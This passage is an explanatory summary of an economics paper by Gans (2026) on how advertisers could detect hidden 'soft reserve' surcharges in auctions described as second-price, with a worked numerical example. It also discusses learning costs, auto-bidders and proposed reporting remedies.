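In *Soft Reserves, Learning and Bid Adjustment in Advertising Auctions*, Gans (2026) tests that argument with a mathematical model. Gans, an economist who once consulted for Amazon on unrelated matters, takes the alleged pricing rule as given and does not judge whether the allegations are true. Whether the argument holds depends on what the platform reports.

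An advertiser can disprove the second-price description with a single click for which it paid its full bid, as long as its reports mark such clicks and exact ties are ruled out. If the reports show only how often it wins and what it can expect to pay, an advertiser that keeps bidding the same amount cannot detect the surcharge, because a high average price could also be due to strong rivals.

An advertiser can detect the surcharge by changing its bid. Suppose it enters 100 auctions in which the highest rival bids are spread evenly between $0 and $10. These could be true second-price auctions, or they could charge the winner's own bid in a random 80% of wins.

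| | Second price | Own bid in 80% of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bid $10: 100 wins | $500 | $900 |
| Bid $9: 90 wins | $405 | $729 |
| Cost of each extra win at $10 | $9.50 | $17.10 |

In a second-price auction, the extra clicks an advertiser wins by bidding higher can't cost more than its bid. With the surcharge, they cost $17.10 each, because the higher bid also raises the price of clicks the advertiser was already winning. An advertiser that values a click at $10 and trusts the second-price description has no reason to try bidding $9, so it never learns what the extra clicks cost.

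An advertiser that suspects a surcharge can still be slow to detect it. In Gans's model, if an advertiser has only a small doubt and bids to maximize its profit in the current auction, it lowers its bid only slightly, which produces little evidence. Halving this doubt doubles the minimum number of auctions the advertiser needs before it considers a surcharge more likely than not. When rivals sometimes bid more than its value, its total loss grows without limit, even though it eventually learns the truth. With marked reports, the loss stays below a fixed amount however long the campaign lasts.

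This suggests that auto-bidders are better protected than people, if they explore. A reinforcement learning agent tries different bids during training and learns from what it pays, so it doesn't depend on a description of the auction rules. But many auto-bidders have the second-price rule built in, because they bid the same multiple of value on every impression. When a surcharge uses up the budget too quickly, such a bidder lowers its multiplier to stay within budget, but it may still bid too much on some impressions and too little on others.

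Widespread learning changes who bears the cost. Zeithammer (2019) proved in *Soft Floors in Auctions* that a related rule, under which winners with low bids pay what they bid, raises no extra revenue from bidders who all draw their values from the same distribution and understand the rule, because they bid less. Gans reaches the same result for soft reserves and adds that when only some advertisers adjust, impressions go to the wrong ones. The extra revenue then comes from advertisers who have not adjusted, probably including many small firms that bid by hand.

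Gans's remedy is to mark each click for which the advertiser is charged its full bid. These marks would not expose a platform that raised prices through the way it trained bidders, for example by using bidding bars, because the winner would still pay a real runner-up's bid. To detect this, an advertiser or regulator would have to see the reward used in training, or compare prices with those in a test market whose bidders trained without the bars.
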